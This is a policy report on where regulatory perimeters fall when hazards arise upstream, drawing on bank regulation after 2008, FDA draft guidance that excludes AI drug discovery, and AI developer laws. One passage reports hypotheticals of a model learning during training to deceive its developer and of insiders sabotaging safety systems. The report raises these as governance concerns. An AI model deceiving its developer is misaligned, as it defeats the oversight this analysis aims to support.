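# Where to draw the regulatory perimeter when AI hazards arise upstream of regulated decisions

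## What a regulatory perimeter is and what it means for a hazard to arise upstream

A regulatory perimeter is the line between the people, activities or things that a set of rules covers and those it does not. The term is most common in finance. In Britain, HM Treasury (2026), in the record of its annual meeting with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on the perimeter, describes it as the financial activities for which a firm needs the FCA's authorisation. Government and Parliament, not the FCA, decide where the line goes. The FCA publishes a report on what lies on either side and where it thinks the line should move. The March 2026 edition has 29 entries.

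A regulatory perimeter can divide what looks like one activity. The FCA oversees business loans under £25,000 to sole traders and to partnerships of two or three people, but not loans to limited companies. A £20,000 van loan to a self-employed plumber is therefore inside the perimeter, but the same loan would be outside it if she first turned her business into a limited company.

Many rules begin to apply at a formal step, such as an application to sell a drug or the public release of a model. An AI system can propose a toxic molecule, design a protein or find a weakness in an encryption scheme well before anyone takes such a step, when there may be no regulator watching. This problem arises in different forms in drug regulation, chemical weapons law, the screening of DNA orders, the EU's AI Act, American state and federal rules for AI developers, and the handling of the encryption weaknesses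 that AI systems found in 2026. Bank regulation after 2008 is also relevant, although AI plays no part in it, because financial regulators have argued about perimeters the longest and supply most of the vocabulary.

### A pesticide maker and its laboratory

Suppose a country bans the sale of any pesticide that an agency hasn't approved, but doesn't require pesticide laboratories to have a licence. A company's chemists make 300 candidate compounds in a year. They choose two, test them on crops and animals, and apply for approval. The agency approves one and refuses the other because it kills bees, so the system works as a control on what farmers spray.

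One of the remaining 298 compounds turned out to be extremely poisonous to people. The chemists dropped it because the agency would never approve it, so the company filed no application and the agency never heard of the compound. The company still has the recipe on its server and a few grams in a freezer.

The perimeter in this story covers the sale of pesticides. The trigger is the fact that brings someone or something under a rule, in this case the plan to sell a pesticide. The decision point is the formal step at which the rule applies, in this case the application for approval. The hazard is the poison together with the knowledge of how to make it. It arose in the laboratory, which is upstream of the decision point, meaning earlier in the chain of events.

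A stricter agency would not help, because it could demand ten more years of tests from every applicant and still learn nothing about a compound that nobody submits. If anything, the agency is more likely to miss the most obviously dangerous compounds, because companies have less reason to submit them.

Checks at the point of sale or approval are a reasonable way to deal with upstream hazards that stay with the product. If the poison had been an impurity in the compound the company meant to sell, it would have travelled down the chain with that compound, and the agency could have caught it at the decision point. These checks fail when the hazard can leave the chain early, through theft, accident or a use that involves no sale.

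### Upstream hazards in practice

Consumer finance has a modest version of the problem. In Britain, companies advertise help with debt, collect the details of people in trouble, and pass them to debt advice firms. The advice firms need authorisation, but many of the companies that find their customers do not. The FCA calls these unregulated "lead generators" a major point of entry to the market for formal debt arrangements, and says it has very limited ability to prevent harm where part of the process happens outside its perimeter.

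The chain is longer for AI. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, divide it into a developer who trains a model, one or more deployers who adapt it, a user, such as a bank, that uses it, and a recipient who is affected. Data protection law and financial regulation mostly address the user. But the user may not know about a risk that someone else built in, because the supplier may keep it confidential or not know about it either. Some risks arise only when several suppliers' components interact. The EU's AI Act also covers developers and deployers, but Reed and colleagues list the activities it regulates as bringing an AI system to market, making it available and starting to use it, all of which happen after the system exists.

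In that account, the hazard reaches a regulated firm that answers for it but lacks the knowledge or control to manage it, which is why Reed and colleagues want regulation to cover the supply chain too. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, are more concerned with hazards that never reach such a firm. They imagine a foreign government stealing a valuable algorithm from an AI developer, an insider sabotaging the developer's safety systems, and a developer using a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets. None of these requires the developer to release anything. They also argue that if a model acquires dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive its developer, it will probably do so during training. The examples are hypothetical, and Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the nature of such properties as "murky and contested".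 Still, the possibility of such events is enough to matter when deciding where a rule should apply, because a check at release would come too late for them.

### What a rule constrains

Two rules can have the same perimeter and work quite differently inside it. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) explain the difference in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*. All three worked at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. They thought imprecise language had confused a long-running debate about financial regulation, and proposed to classify each measure by what it constrains.

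They define an activity-based rule as one that constrains an activity on its own and that the regulator calibrates by looking at that activity alone. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities within a firm, and the regulator calibrates it by looking at more than one part of the firm's balance sheet.

A loan-to-value limit is an activity-based rule that caps a mortgage at some fraction of the property's value. With a limit of 80 per cent, a buyer of a $500,000 house can borrow at most $400,000. A supervisor can apply the rule knowing only the size of the loan and the value of the house, whatever else the lender does.

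A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based. Capital is, roughly, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. The rule sets a floor under this ratio:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The denominator adds up the bank's loans and other assets after multiplying each by a weight for its riskiness. Take a hypothetical bank with $50 billion of mortgages at a weight of 50 per cent and $30 billion of business loans at a weight of 100 per cent. Its risk-weighted assets are 25 + 30 = $55 billion, so a floor of 10 per cent means $5.5 billion of capital. If the bank wants to lend another $10 billion to businesses, it must add $1 billion of capital or cut its mortgages by $20 billion. The rule is entity-based because what the bank may do in one line of business depends on what it does in another and on how it funds itself.

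Some measures resemble both entity-based and activity-based rules. One is the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that regulators raise or lower according to lending in the whole economy. Borio and colleagues class it as entity-based because its effect depends on each bank's whole balance sheet. Their conditions for preferring one kind of rule to the other depend on whether the danger starts with an activity or with the failure of a firm.

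### What triggers a rule

Writers on AI policy usually use "entity-based" differently, to mean that a firm's characteristics decide whether a rule covers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend this approach for developers of the most advanced AI. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research towards broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They contrast this approach with model-based triggers and use-based rules. A model-based trigger depends on a property of an AI model, usually the computing power used to train it. A use-based rule applies to a particular use of AI, such as screening job applicants.

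The two senses of "entity-based" are partly related. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want the duties themselves to address the risks of a developer's activities "considered as a whole", which is close to what the BIS economists mean. But the BIS definition concerns the constraint, while the usual AI definition concerns the trigger. Readers who miss this difference will see disagreements between the two literatures that don't exist. This report counts both kinds of rule as entity-based and specifies whether it means the trigger or the constraint where the difference matters.

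A rule can constrain a single activity but be triggered by the type of firm carrying it out. Borio and colleagues note that loan-to-value limits, which constrain lending, often apply only to certain types of firm, notably banks. They add that this creates scope for arbitrage, since another type of lender can make a loan that a bank may not.

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on AI developers, combines the two the other way round, with a model-based trigger and duties that govern how the firm behaves. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it trains, or starts to train, one general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. One duty is not to retaliate against employees responsible for managing safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. This protection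 also covers reports of dangers from the company's other general-purpose models, including ones too small to have triggered the law.

| Rule | What triggers coverage | What the rule constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide approval (invented) | Planning to sell a pesticide | The sale of that product |
| Loan-to-value limit for banks only | Being a bank | One activity, lending against property |
| Minimum bank capital | Being a bank | The bank's activities in combination |
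| Proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan | Spending over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research | The developer's risky activities as a whole |
| SB 53, protection of whistleblowers | Training one model above 10^26 operations | The developer's treatment of its safety staff |

Triggers are mostly proxies. Legislators who worry about dangerous AI would ideally write a capability trigger, based on a model's measured abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes close in its definition of frontier AI, which includes systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. It concedes that such a cut-off has problems, and observes that regulators more often rely on computing power, revenue or spending. A proxy can also become a worse measure of what it stands for, and the paper gives the computing power used for a model's initial training as an example. This weakness in a trigger is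 separate from whether the duties are good and whether they apply early enough to catch the hazard.

### Migration and coverage gaps

An activity can be outside a perimeter for two reasons. The first is migration, in which an activity moves out of the perimeter because a rule made it more expensive inside. Suppose the pesticide agency makes approval much more expensive, and the company responds by selling the same compound as a wood preservative, which needs no approval. The second is a coverage gap, such as the laboratory, which was never inside the perimeter and which the company did not put outside to save money.

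The International Monetary Fund's *Effective Shadow Banking Regulation Must Cover Activities and Entities* (2014) uses a grid of four activities and three types of firm to show how migration defeats a rule. If regulation covers only one type of firm, an activity can move to another type. A rule on the activity itself would catch that move, but it would miss firms that switch to a different activity with much the same economic result, as the seller of wood preservative did. The economist Charles Goodhart called the general tendency to move outside regulation the boundary problem.

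Migration is a response to a rule, whereas a coverage gap exists before the rule has any effect. The distinction matters partly for evidence. If an activity migrates, it should shrink inside the perimeter and grow outside it once the rule takes effect. A researcher can then try to estimate leakage, the share of the rule's intended effect that migration undoes. A coverage gap produces no such shift, and the size of an unregulated activity does not show whether it results from migration or a coverage gap. For example, *The Perimeter of Financial Regulation* (Carvajal, Dodd and colleagues, 2009) cites an estimate that bank-like firms outside bank-like regulation held about $10 trillion of assets in the United States in late 2007, roughly as much as the banks. Some of the risk outside the banks was there because firms had exploited differences between rules. But policymakers had also chosen to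 keep the perimeter narrow, on the argument that market discipline would restrain the other firms and that wider rules would cost too much.

Migration and coverage gaps also call for different remedies. When an activity has migrated, tightening the original rule may drive out more of it. Regulators can instead regulate the activity where it has moved or reduce the cost of staying inside the perimeter. Neither loosening nor tightening the rule closes a coverage gap. Someone has to decide whether to extend the perimeter, and there may have been good reasons for leaving the activity out. Carvajal and colleagues favoured a wider perimeter for finance but warned that extending it brings compliance costs, lost output and new opportunities for arbitrage. Closing a gap can therefore create the conditions for migration.

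General-purpose chatbots are a current example of a gap. People increasingly ask ChatGPT or Claude for help with financial decisions. The FCA does not treat the answers as regulated advice, so users do not have access to the Financial Ombudsman or the compensation scheme. A language model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice probably does fall within the perimeter. Nobody moved the chatbots outside the perimeter to avoid the rules, but some demand may have moved there. The FCA describes individual regulated advice as often expensive, and some chatbot users might otherwise have paid for it. For now the FCA is concentrating on helping consumers understand the boundary. At their meeting in April 2026, the FCA and HM Treasury agreed to work together to understand how AI is affecting the perimeter.

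### Five questions for each case

Cases as far apart as mortgage lending and protein design become comparable when the same five questions apply to each.

1. Where does the hazard arise? For the pesticide maker the answer is the laboratory, at the moment the chemists make the poison and record how they did it.
2. Which decision do the rules attach to? Here it is the approval of a product for sale.
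3. What triggers coverage? It may be a fact about a firm, an activity or a model. The pesticide maker's trigger is its plan to sell.
4. What stays outside? The laboratory does, along with every compound that the company abandons. This is also the place to ask whether an activity moved out or was never in.
5. What have governments, companies or others done to reach it? A legislature could license the pesticide laboratory, which would extend the perimeter upstream. It could instead require the sellers of a few essential ingredients to check their customers. That would leave the laboratory unlicensed and put the check at a chokepoint, a step that most routes to harm must pass through and where a check is practical.

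## Bank rules after 2008 and the lending that moved outside them

Banks lend mostly with other people's money, and a bank that loses enough of it can fail and cause other firms to fail. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, regulators made banks hold more capital and discouraged some kinds of risky lending. Some of that lending moved to nonbanks, which are lenders that do not take deposits, such as investment funds, finance companies and insurers. In *From Banks to Nonbanks*, Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) studied syndicated loans, which several lenders make together to one company. They estimate that the nonbank share of this market rose from just over 30 per cent during the crisis to nearly 50 per cent.

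A bank supervisor does not wait for an application, unlike the agency in the pesticide example. The hazard is a risky loan made with borrowed money, which the supervisor can see when the lender is a bank. The rules are therefore weaker in whom they cover than in when they apply. Capital requirements apply only to banks, so a fund can make the same loan outside the perimeter.

### Goodhart's boundary problem

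Goodhart (2008) argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* that an effective rule puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to firms just outside the perimeter, and that business then moves to the firms outside.

Suppose a bank must fund 8 per cent of each loan with capital. Its shareholders expect a return of 10 per cent a year, while depositors and other creditors accept 4 per cent. A £100 loan then costs the bank £4.48 a year to fund, of which 80 pence goes to shareholders and £3.68 to depositors and other creditors. A finance company outside the rules can fund the same loan for £4.60, so the bank can offer the better price. The regulator then raises the requirement to 12 per cent. The bank's cost rises to £4.72, and the finance company, whose cost is still £4.60, becomes the cheaper lender.

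The example assumes that shareholders still expect a 10 per cent return after the extra capital makes the bank safer. If they accepted less, the bank's costs would rise less or not at all, and the borrower would have little reason to leave. Economists disagree about how expensive capital is for banks.

How much lending moves also depends on how easily borrowers can replace their bank. A large company can choose between a bank, a fund and the bond market, while a corner shop may have only its bank. But some migration is a normal side effect of any effective rule. Goodhart expected the problem to affect his own proposal with Avinash Persaud for capital requirements that vary over time. He thought critics of any boundary would be partly right.

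Before the crisis, many banks moved loans outside the regulatory boundary but kept much of the risk. Under the first international accord on bank capital, a bank with £100 of ordinary business loans needed £8 of capital. It could instead transfer the loans to a separate company, such as a conduit or a structured investment vehicle, which paid for them by selling short-term debt to investors. The bank often promised to lend to this company if investors stopped buying the debt. The accord required no capital against a promise that lasted a year or less, so the requirement could fall from £8 to nothing while the bank remained exposed to the loans. In 2007 many investors stopped buying, and several banks took assets back onto their balance sheets.

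Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, later wrote that investments too risky for traditional banks had often migrated to what he called the shadow banking sector. Albuquerque and colleagues open their paper with this passage, which describes the tendency but not its size.

### Measuring leakage in Britain

Pre-crisis Britain offered an unusually good chance to measure the migration of lending. Most countries set the same minimum capital ratio, 8 per cent, for all their banks. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British supervisor, set a separate minimum for each bank, as high as 23 per cent, and revised it from time to time. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) used confidential records of these minimums from 1998 to 2007, which included 132 changes.

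The FSA's perimeter also divided the foreign banks in Britain. Subsidiaries, which were separate companies, had to meet the FSA's capital requirements. Branches were part of the foreign parent and followed its home country's capital rules. The sample had 173 branches and 104 regulated banks, 56 of which were foreign subsidiaries.

The researchers first studied the regulated banks. A bank might lend less because its customers wanted less credit, so the researchers tracked employment in the industries each bank lent to. A bank might also lend less because its loans were going bad, which could itself prompt the FSA to demand more capital, but they found that a bank's write-offs did not predict changes in its capital requirement. This fits the FSA's reviews at the time, which concentrated on a bank's organisation and systems. After these checks, a requirement one percentage point higher reduced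 a bank's lending growth by a cumulative 5.7 to 8 percentage points. Banks seem to have met the higher ratio by lending less, since the researchers found no significant increase in the capital they held.

For each foreign branch, they then built a comparison group of regulated banks that lent to the same industries. They used only the changes in that group's lending that changes in capital requirements could explain. When the requirements reduced the group's lending by 1 per cent, the branch increased its own by about 3 per cent.

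A 3 per cent increase in lending by the branches would offset only about a third of a 1 per cent cut by the regulated banks, because the branches were much smaller. The average regulated bank had £9.5 billion of loans and the average branch £630 million. Multiplying by the number of institutions gives about £988 billion for the regulated banks and £109 billion for the branches, so the cut would be £9.9 billion and the increase £3.3 billion.

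This fraction is the leakage:

leakage = extra lending outside the perimeter ÷ cut in lending inside it

If a new requirement leads regulated banks to cut their lending by £100 and the branches lend £33 more in response, leakage is 33 per cent. Total lending still falls by £67, so a rule can have most of its effect despite large leakage.

Aiyar and colleagues call their figure a rough estimate, and probably a lower bound on total leakage because it leaves out bonds and loans from abroad. It also leaves out mortgages, which British banks often moved to off-balance-sheet vehicles in those years. The borrowers who switched to branches were still using regulated lenders, but under another country's capital rules instead of the FSA's. Agreements between supervisors can reduce this sort of leakage. Under Basel III, the current international accord, when a country raises its countercyclical buffer,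 other countries are supposed to apply the increase to their own banks' lending there.

The size of the leakage also depends on what the regulator intended. If the aim is to cool a lending boom, every pound that a branch lends in place of a regulated bank reduces the rule's effect. A rule meant to make a particular bank less likely to fail can succeed completely even when all of the lost business moves to a competitor. The FSA mainly pursued the second aim in these years, although its decisions together amounted to something close to the first. The calculation also treats every pound of lending as equally dangerous.

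### The American guidance on leveraged lending

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover. In March 2013 the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued joint guidance on these loans. They warned that total debt above six times a company's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation was a concern in most industries. In November 2014 they added answers to frequently asked questions. The guidance applied only to banks, so it did not stop a fund from lending to the same company on the same terms.

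Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) found in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* that the guidance reduced leveraged lending mainly at large, closely supervised banks, and only after the 2014 clarification. This timing suggests that banks responded more to what they expected supervisors to enforce than to the original text. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks, which borrowed more from banks to fund it, so part of the risk returned to the banking system.

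The risk returns to banks in a different form. A bank might once have lent $100 directly to an indebted company. Now a fund makes the loan with $50 from its investors and $50 borrowed from the bank. This one loan is safer for the bank, which has half as much at stake and loses money only after the investors have lost their $50. But the bank now depends on the fund's judgement about the company, and its supervisor sees a loan to a fund. If many such companies default together, the bank may discover that several funds it lends to have made similar loans.

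Kim, Plosser and Santos did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks. This weakens the simplest objection to migration, that loans get worse once nobody supervises them. They concluded that the guidance had reduced leveraged lending by banks, but were less sure that it had achieved its broader purpose of reducing the danger to the financial system.

The OCC and FDIC rescinded the guidance on 5 December 2025, with immediate effect (OCC and FDIC 2025). They said it was too restrictive, had pushed leveraged lending "outside of the regulatory perimeter", and covered some loans it was never meant to cover, including loans to financially strong companies. The Government Accountability Office had also found that the guidance counted as a rule subject to congressional review, but the agencies had never submitted it to Congress. Banks supervised by the OCC or the FDIC now decide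 for themselves what counts as a leveraged loan and follow general principles of prudent lending.

The Federal Reserve did not join the OCC and FDIC in withdrawing the leveraged lending guidance at the time. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025), a law firm's note from the same month, describes the Fed's version as still in place but of doubtful legal effect.

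### Estimates from many countries

Evidence from one country or one rule may not generalise. Albuquerque and colleagues looked for the same pattern in syndicated loans made between 2000 and 2019 by 5,904 lenders from 22 countries, nearly half of them nonbanks. Where possible, they compared what banks and nonbanks lent to the same company in the same quarter. A company that wants less credit should borrow less from both, so a difference between them probably comes from the lenders. To measure regulation, Albuquerque and colleagues counted each country's steps to tighten or loosen rules that affect bank lending, such as limits on credit growth. They then removed the part of this measure that could be predicted from economic conditions.

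After a tightening of typical size (one standard deviation), banks cut their lending by 2.0 per cent. Nonbank lending rose by 2.5 per cent relative to bank lending, but hardly changed in absolute terms. Also accounting for changes in monetary policy reduced the relative gain to 1.6 per cent.

A rising nonbank share is weak evidence of migration unless lending outside the perimeter also grows. Suppose banks and nonbanks each lend £50. If banks cut back by 2 per cent, to £49, and nonbanks stay at £50, the nonbank share rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent, but leakage as defined above is zero.

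*Banking on Nonbanks* (Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers and a fourth colleague, found that nonbank lending did grow inside banking groups. Many large banks belong to groups that also own nonbanks, especially investment banks and broker-dealers. The paper matched 963 banking groups in 27 countries to their subsidiaries and followed their lending from 2005 to 2023. After a tightening, the bank subsidiaries lent 1.0 per cent less and the nonbank subsidiaries 1.0 per cent more. On average, groups made up for more than half of the cut in this way. American groups account for most of the result. Independent nonbanks, which cannot draw on a parent bank for funding, lost ground to nonbanks owned by banking groups. That may help explain why the earlier paper found so little growth among nonbanks as a whole.

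When regulators tightened capital requirements, by contrast, the nonbank subsidiaries cut their lending relative to the banks in the same group. This is probably because capital rules often apply to the group as a whole, so moving a loan between subsidiaries saves no capital. Rules that constrain a firm's activities in combination, which the BIS economists call "entity-based", have this advantage only within the group. In Britain, for example, capital requirements led borrowers to switch to the foreign branches.

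The evidence on risk is mixed. The 2025 paper found that banks shifted some of their lending from ordinary companies to nonbanks after a tightening, which fits the American experience with leveraged loans. It found no sign that nonbanks responded to a tightening by favouring riskier borrowers. But nonbanks generally lend to riskier companies than banks do. They also tend to have less stable funding and typically cannot borrow from a central bank in an emergency. Companies with a nonbank lender kept up their investment and employment better than others after a tightening, but their estimated probability of default rose.

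### Whether to extend the perimeter or ease the rule

One response to the evidence is to extend the perimeter to cover lending by any firm, not only banks. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that including nonbanks would limit leakage and make the financial system more resilient, although they did not test this. For example, a limit on a borrower's debt could apply to every lender, so that a company a bank had to refuse could not get the loan from a fund instead.

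Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *When regulation reshapes markets*, a speech given in May (Bowman, 2026). She accepts that banks needed more capital after 2008, but argues that some requirements became excessive relative to the risk and that banks responded by cutting back or charging more. By her figures, the banks' share of American corporate lending fell from 48 per cent in 2015 to 29 per cent in 2025. She wants the rules corrected so that banks can compete.

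Her main example is a March 2026 proposal to lower the risk weight on loans to financially strong companies, generally from 100 to 65 per cent. If a bank must hold capital equal to 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a $100 loan would then require $6.50 of capital instead of $10. Under the current rules, Bowman said, a bank gets better treatment when it lends to a private credit fund, a nonbank that lends investors' money to companies, than when it lends directly to a creditworthy company.

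Bowman thinks that some of the riskier loans belong outside banks, with investors who have agreed to leave their money in for years, whereas depositors can withdraw theirs suddenly. Business development companies, American funds that lend mainly to smaller firms, make most of their loans at 4 percentage points or more above a benchmark rate, while large banks make most of theirs at 2 points or less above it.

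The leakage studies cannot settle this disagreement. They show that stricter rules move some lending, but a rule can do that whether it is too strict or about right. The answer depends on how dangerous the lending is after it moves, and on that question the finding by Kim, Plosser and Santos is awkward for both camps. If nonbanks lend as carefully as banks, there is less reason to extend bank rules to them, but also less reason to worry that lending has left the banks, except where the nonbanks borrow the money from banks.

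Bowman also seems too confident when she says there is "no mystery" about what moved corporate lending away from banks. Banks' share would also fall if other lenders made more loans that banks would never have made, and her own figures on interest rates suggest that much of the business development companies' lending is of that kind. Monetary policy matters too. In the 22-country study, a typical tightening of monetary policy raised nonbank lending by 4.6 per cent relative to bank lending, nearly three times the effect of a typical tightening of bank rules. Regulation may still have been important, but it is hard to say how much of the fall from 48 to 29 per cent would reverse if the rules were easier.

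The strongest case for easing bank rules concerns the favourable treatment of loans to funds. This treatment gives banks a reason to lend through an intermediary even when the intermediary adds nothing, and Albuquerque and colleagues also name it as a possible cause of the shift in bank lending towards nonbanks. Removing it would reduce the migration of lending without a new regulator or a wider perimeter. The case is weaker for loans that really are risky, because making them cheaper for banks would bring the risk back inside the perimeter along with the lending.

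Supervisors can also try to monitor firms outside the regulatory perimeter without extending it. American banks currently report loans to hedge funds, private equity funds, private credit funds and several other borrowers under a single industry code. Bowman said that the Federal Reserve would require the largest banks to report the assets, income and debt levels of the nonbanks they lend to. This would help supervisors notice when risk was returning to the banks through their own loans, though it would not constrain the nonbanks.

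### Moving the perimeter one firm at a time

American law also lets officials bring a particular nonbank inside the perimeter. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010, with the Treasury Secretary as chair and the heads of the main federal financial regulators among its members. If the council decides that a nonbank's failure or activities could threaten the country's financial stability, it can place the firm under Federal Reserve supervision. This step, called designation, requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members, including the Secretary.

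Designation is entity-based in both trigger and constraint, because the council decides which firm to cover and the Federal Reserve then supervises the whole firm. In principle, this lets the perimeter follow business that has moved outside it without a new law each time, but the council has designated only four nonbanks in this way, all in 2013 and 2014: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the finance company GE Capital. A federal court overturned MetLife's designation in 2016. GE Capital sold most of its business and lost its designation the same year, and the council released the other two during the first Trump administration. *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, an article in American Banker, notes that the council has not designated a firm in more than a decade.

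The council has also changed its policy on when to use the power. In 2019 it adopted an activity-based approach, in which it would first look for risky activities across the market and ask existing regulators to deal with them. Designation became a last resort, and the council had to weigh its costs against its benefits and consider how likely the firm was to get into financial trouble. In 2023, under the Biden administration, the council dropped these conditions and gave designation the same priority as its other tools. CREFC's *FSOC Proposes Changes to Nonbank “Systemically Important” Designation* (2026), a note from a trade association for commercial property lenders, describes the 2023 version as making designation easier.

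On 25 March 2026 the council voted unanimously for a proposal that, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), would generally restore the 2019 approach and limit designation to risks that an activity-based approach cannot or does not adequately address. In the U.S. Treasury announcement, Secretary Scott Bessent said that the council should look at risky activities and practices across markets before singling out firms.

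There is a good argument for this order when many firms do the same risky thing, because designating one private credit fund would give its customers a reason to move to another, which is Goodhart's problem on a smaller scale. But the council can only recommend rules for an activity to a regulator that has the authority to write them, and for some nonbank activities no regulator may have enough authority. Designation was meant partly for those cases, so a very high bar for it leaves the council with few options if a recommendation fails.

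The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) set a deadline of 14 May 2026 for public comments on the proposal. At its meeting on 29 September, the council heard that the financial system remained resilient. The only votes mentioned in *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), a Treasury summary of the meeting, were to approve a budget and the minutes of the July meeting.

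## US drug regulation and the exclusion of AI used in drug discovery

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its rules apply to any company that wants to sell a drug, so business can't escape them by moving to a different type of firm, as some lending did after 2008. Their weak point is timing, because a company must go to the FDA before it tests a new compound on people, but by then it may have spent years on discovery, the search for a compound worth developing. Companies now use AI for some of that search, but the FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug development excludes discovery.

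### What the draft covers

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is non-binding draft guidance, issued for public comment. It covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company might use such a model to predict how a drug moves through the body or to process reports of side effects. The FDA's drug centre had already handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

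The FDA writes that the draft "does not address the use of AI models (1) in drug discovery". The draft also excludes office uses, such as help with writing a submission, that don't affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of a study. In a footnote, the FDA acknowledges that the drug life cycle "generally also includes drug discovery", but for this draft it limits the term to the nonclinical phase (laboratory and animal studies), clinical trials, manufacturing and the period after a drug goes on sale.

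The agency evidently considered including discovery and decided against it. Its 2023 discussion paper on AI covered all phases of drug development, according to a timeline in Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. The FDA did not explain the exclusion in the footnote or the draft's section on scope.

### Context of use and the seven steps

The central idea of the draft is "context of use", meaning the specific role and scope of an AI model in answering a question. In the FDA's hypothetical example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to predict, from laboratory results and other characteristics, which participants are at low risk and can go home. The context of use is sorting participants by the model's prediction alone.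 If doctors also assessed each person, the context of use would be different, and the FDA might need less evidence about the same model.

The FDA recommends seven steps for assessing whether a model's output is credible:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
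6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk in step 3 combines model influence, which is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong answer could do. Both are high for Drug A, so the model risk is high. In another example, a manufacturer uses AI to check images of vials of Drug B, an injectable, for the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model influence is low and the model risk is medium. The FDA may ask for full details of a high-risk model's design and training data, but for very little about some low-risk models.

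All seven steps require a question that matters to a regulator. The company does not always have to raise that question in an application to the FDA, because the draft also covers what companies do to comply with FDA rules, and some records stay with the company unless an inspector asks for them. But the question always concerns a drug covered by those rules, and the danger is a wrong answer about that drug.

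Discovery is hard to fit into this scheme. A chemist might ask a model which of 10,000 molecules to make first. The model influence is high, but the decision consequence for patients is low because a wrong answer wastes only a few weeks in the laboratory. The FDA also defines model risk as the possibility of a harmful incorrect decision, "and not risk intrinsic to the model". But the more accurately a model predicts toxicity, the more useful its list of rejected compounds would be to someone looking for a poison. Deleting the exclusion would do little to reduce this hazard, because the seven steps would still test only whether the model was reliable.

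### One compound from the list to the market

Suppose a company asks an AI model for new painkillers and receives a list of 10,000 candidates. Its chemists make 200 of them, including one they call P-41. Nobody has to tell the FDA about the list or the 200 compounds.

The company tests the compounds on cells and then gives the best few to animals. It still does not have to file anything with the FDA, though it can ask the agency for advice. If it wants to use its main animal safety studies in an application, the laboratory that runs them must follow the FDA's rules on good laboratory practice, and FDA inspectors can check that it did.

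The draft guidance may become relevant at this point. An AI model is within the draft's scope if the company submits the model's toxicity prediction in place of some animal studies, but not if the same prediction only helped the chemists choose P-41. Because scope depends on how a model is used, the same model can be inside the perimeter for one use and outside it for another.

Before anyone takes P-41, the company must file an investigational new drug application. It has to tell the FDA what P-41 is, how it is made, what the animal studies found and how the company will run the trial. The trial can begin after 30 days if the FDA doesn't object and an ethics board has approved it. During the trial, the company must report serious and unexpected suspected reactions within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening.

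If the trials go well, the company files a marketing application with full reports of its studies, manufacturing details and a proposed label. The FDA then approves or refuses P-41. After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects.

None of these filings has to include the rest of the original list. Of the other 9,999 candidates, 9,800 exist only as entries in a file, and 199 exist or once existed in the laboratory. The company can delete, publish, sell or keep what it knows about them without informing the FDA. The rules are stricter for a compound that fails later. If a safety concern led the company to withdraw its application to test P-41, it would have to tell the FDA why, and the doctors running the trial would have to return or dispose of their remaining supplies.

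### Whether later tests make an early check unnecessary

The main argument for excluding discovery from regulation is that P-41 must get through animal studies, the FDA's review of the trial plan and the trials themselves before a pharmacy can sell it. A bad suggestion from an AI model therefore usually costs the company money and harms no patient. An early check would also be wasteful, because reviewers would have to examine thousands of candidates that the company will never give to anyone to protect patients from one unsafe drug.

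Later tests sometimes miss a drug's dangers. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure after a first dose of TGN1412, an antibody that had seemed safe in monkeys. But reviewing how its makers discovered the antibody probably would not have helped. European regulators responded with stricter advice on first trials in humans, including how to choose the starting dose, and the trial stage seems to have been the right place to act.

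The argument is weaker if the later tests depend on the model that chose the compound. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 candidates are toxic and the company's toxicity model misses 5 per cent of them, so 100 toxic compounds pass. An animal test that also misses 5 per cent, but whose errors are unrelated to the model's, would pass only five of those 100. If the company instead ran the same model again and offered the result as evidence of safety, all 100 would pass.

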